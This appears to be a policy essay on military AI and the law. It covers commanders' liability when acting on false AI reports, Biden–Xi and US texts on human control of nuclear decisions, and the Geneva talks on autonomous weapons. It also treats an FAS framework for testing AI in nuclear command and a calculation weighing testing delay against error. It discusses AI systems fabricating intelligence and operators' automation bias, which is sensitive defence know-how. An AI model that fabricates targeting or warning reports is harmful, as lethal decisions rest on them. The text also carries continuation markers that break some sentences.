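A commander can act on a false belief without breaking the law. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for laying waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, as he retreated. He had wrongly believed that Soviet forces would pursue him. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had judged honestly on the facts as they appeared to him. By the same reasoning, a commander who reasonably believes a false report from an AI system could kill civilians without committing a crime.

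The Belgrade embassy bombing produced a similar result. A committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal advised against an investigation. It thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, nor senior leaders for acting on wrong information from another agency. In an organisation where each office relies on the one before it, this reasoning could excuse nearly everybody.

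However, the same committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. That duty is more useful for AI because it applies before anyone proposes a target. A headquarters that has never measured how often its software is wrong would struggle to argue that it evaluates intelligence effectively. This argument is by analogy, and a court might not accept it.

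The United States would struggle to show that it did everything feasible at Minab, since commanders reportedly disregarded warnings about old records. It had also largely chosen both the number of targets and the deadline, which would weaken any defense that planners had too many targets to check in time.

The duty to verify applies to attacks during a war, but a different body of law governs the decision to start one. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. When the United States claimed self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, the International Court of Justice required it to prove that Iran had attacked it, and found the evidence insufficient. So a sincere belief may not be enough to justify going to war. But the court ruled in 2003, some 15 years after the attacks, so its standard offers little protection to people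 who might die in a war that starts by mistake.

### Promises about who decides

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no way to verify compliance. Still, two rival nuclear powers agreed on a limit for military AI, and neither had an obvious interest in breaking it.

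The statement concerns the decision itself. American texts on the same subject differ in how much of the process before it they cover.

| Text | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decisions |
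| Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate |

Only the 2022 review includes the word "informing", which covers the officers who assess a warning as well as the president who hears it. About 60 states endorsed similar wording at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

Even that wording does not require the information to be accurate. Suppose an AI tool wrongly concludes that an enemy is preparing to attack. An analyst approves the conclusion, a general presents it to the president, and she orders a launch after a sensor reports missiles. Humans have controlled every step, and every promise in the table has been kept. The president may have followed her advisers' reasoning carefully and made the right decision for the situation they described.

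States can instead agree to share information that helps them judge a warning. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles. If Moscow has announced a test for Tuesday morning, an American president who knows this has reason to doubt that a missile launched then is the start of an attack. The notice helps whether a radar operator or an AI system raises the alarm.

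In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents. It might limit the damage after someone discovers an error. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship and found ordinary pumps, Washington could have used the channel to explain quickly that the intelligence was false and that the United States had not meant to provoke a conflict.

A channel is less likely to correct a false belief before anyone acts on it. A government that is wrongly sure a ship carries nuclear components doesn't know it has an error to report. If Beijing learned of the planned boarding and said the cargo was harmless, the denial would be weak evidence, because American officials would expect it whether or not it was true. An offer to have the ship inspected at a neutral port would be much stronger evidence, because a government hiding nuclear components would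 be less likely to make it. The channel would be more useful if both sides had agreed in advance on what kinds of proof they could offer.

### The Geneva talks

In early September 2026, hundreds of diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a text on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, the draft required a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. Three people familiar with the talks said the American and Russian delegations had this clause removed on the last day, during about 15 hours of closed negotiations. Requirements that AI systems act "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed.

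The lost clause would have addressed the point at which a commander comes to believe a machine's conclusion. Its effect would have depended on what counted as a check, because an officer could have satisfied its wording without learning anything new, by comparing a proposed target with the database that supplied it. A stronger version would require a check against recent evidence from a separate source.

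The negotiated text is advisory but could lead to a binding treaty. Delegations were due to return to Geneva in November to decide whether to seek one. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said the United States and Russia do not support binding rules and have disproportionate influence over the talks.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of states have endorsed. It calls for training so that people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not binding either, but it addresses how well the person deciding can judge a system's output, which a promise about who decides does not.

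### Testing AI in the nuclear system

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* accepts that AI will probably play a larger part in early warning and decision support, and proposes a standard way to assess its risks first. The memo argues that AI creates problems that keeping a human in the loop does not solve. A person who defers too readily to a system may end up watching decisions instead of making them.

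Five bodies would write the framework, including US Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernisation and lacks AI specialists.

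Under the framework, evaluators would test how often a model fabricates under realistic conditions, using data like the nuclear system's, which may be highly secret. They would also test how operators work with the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the model and its operators together. Early-warning software would face stricter scrutiny than software that models how warheads age, where an error is less likely to affect a decision in a crisis.

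The second kind of test is especially valuable because most published experiments on automation bias used volunteers with nothing at stake. But it can't rule out very rare errors. As a rule of thumb, testers who see no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a team accepts a false warning less than once in 10,000 times, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten trials a day.

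The framework would also miss part of the danger, because it covers only AI within NC3, while Shanahan worries mainly about conventional intelligence that reaches leaders from outside it. One remedy would be to also assess the claims that enter NC3, so that a warning officer could see which came from AI.

### The cost of delay

Pentagon leaders argue that caution carries risks too. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January memorandum as saying that "speed wins", and the new targeting doctrine warns that rivals' progress may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said AI could improve decisions and strengthen deterrence, but he also wanted research into the cascading risks it might create. Congress accepted part of this argument in its 2026 act, which told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down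 when setting security requirements for contractors.

Delaying a new model to test it can leave commanders with worse information. Suppose a targeting tool gets 50 of the 1,000 targets it proposes each month wrong, and a new model is expected to get 30 wrong. Two months of testing would then lead to 40 avoidable mistakes. But the new model might have a hidden flaw that makes it get 300 targets wrong each month. If commanders took two months to notice, the new model would make 500 more mistakes than the old tool would have made in that time.

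If the chance of such a flaw is one in 20, fielding the model at once prevents 38 mistakes on average and causes 25, so the Pentagon's leaders are right. If the chance is one in ten, it prevents 36 and causes 50, so they should test first. The two choices break even at about 7%. Nobody can know whether a model's chance of a flaw is above or below that without some testing, but a short trial alongside the old tool might be enough to find out.

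This calculation works for errors that commanders can survive and learn from. In nuclear warning, a single error could kill more people than years of better information would save, and there might be nobody left to correct the software. The case for speed is also weaker there because the present system works without the new model, and leaders can gain time in other ways, such as deciding not to launch on warning.
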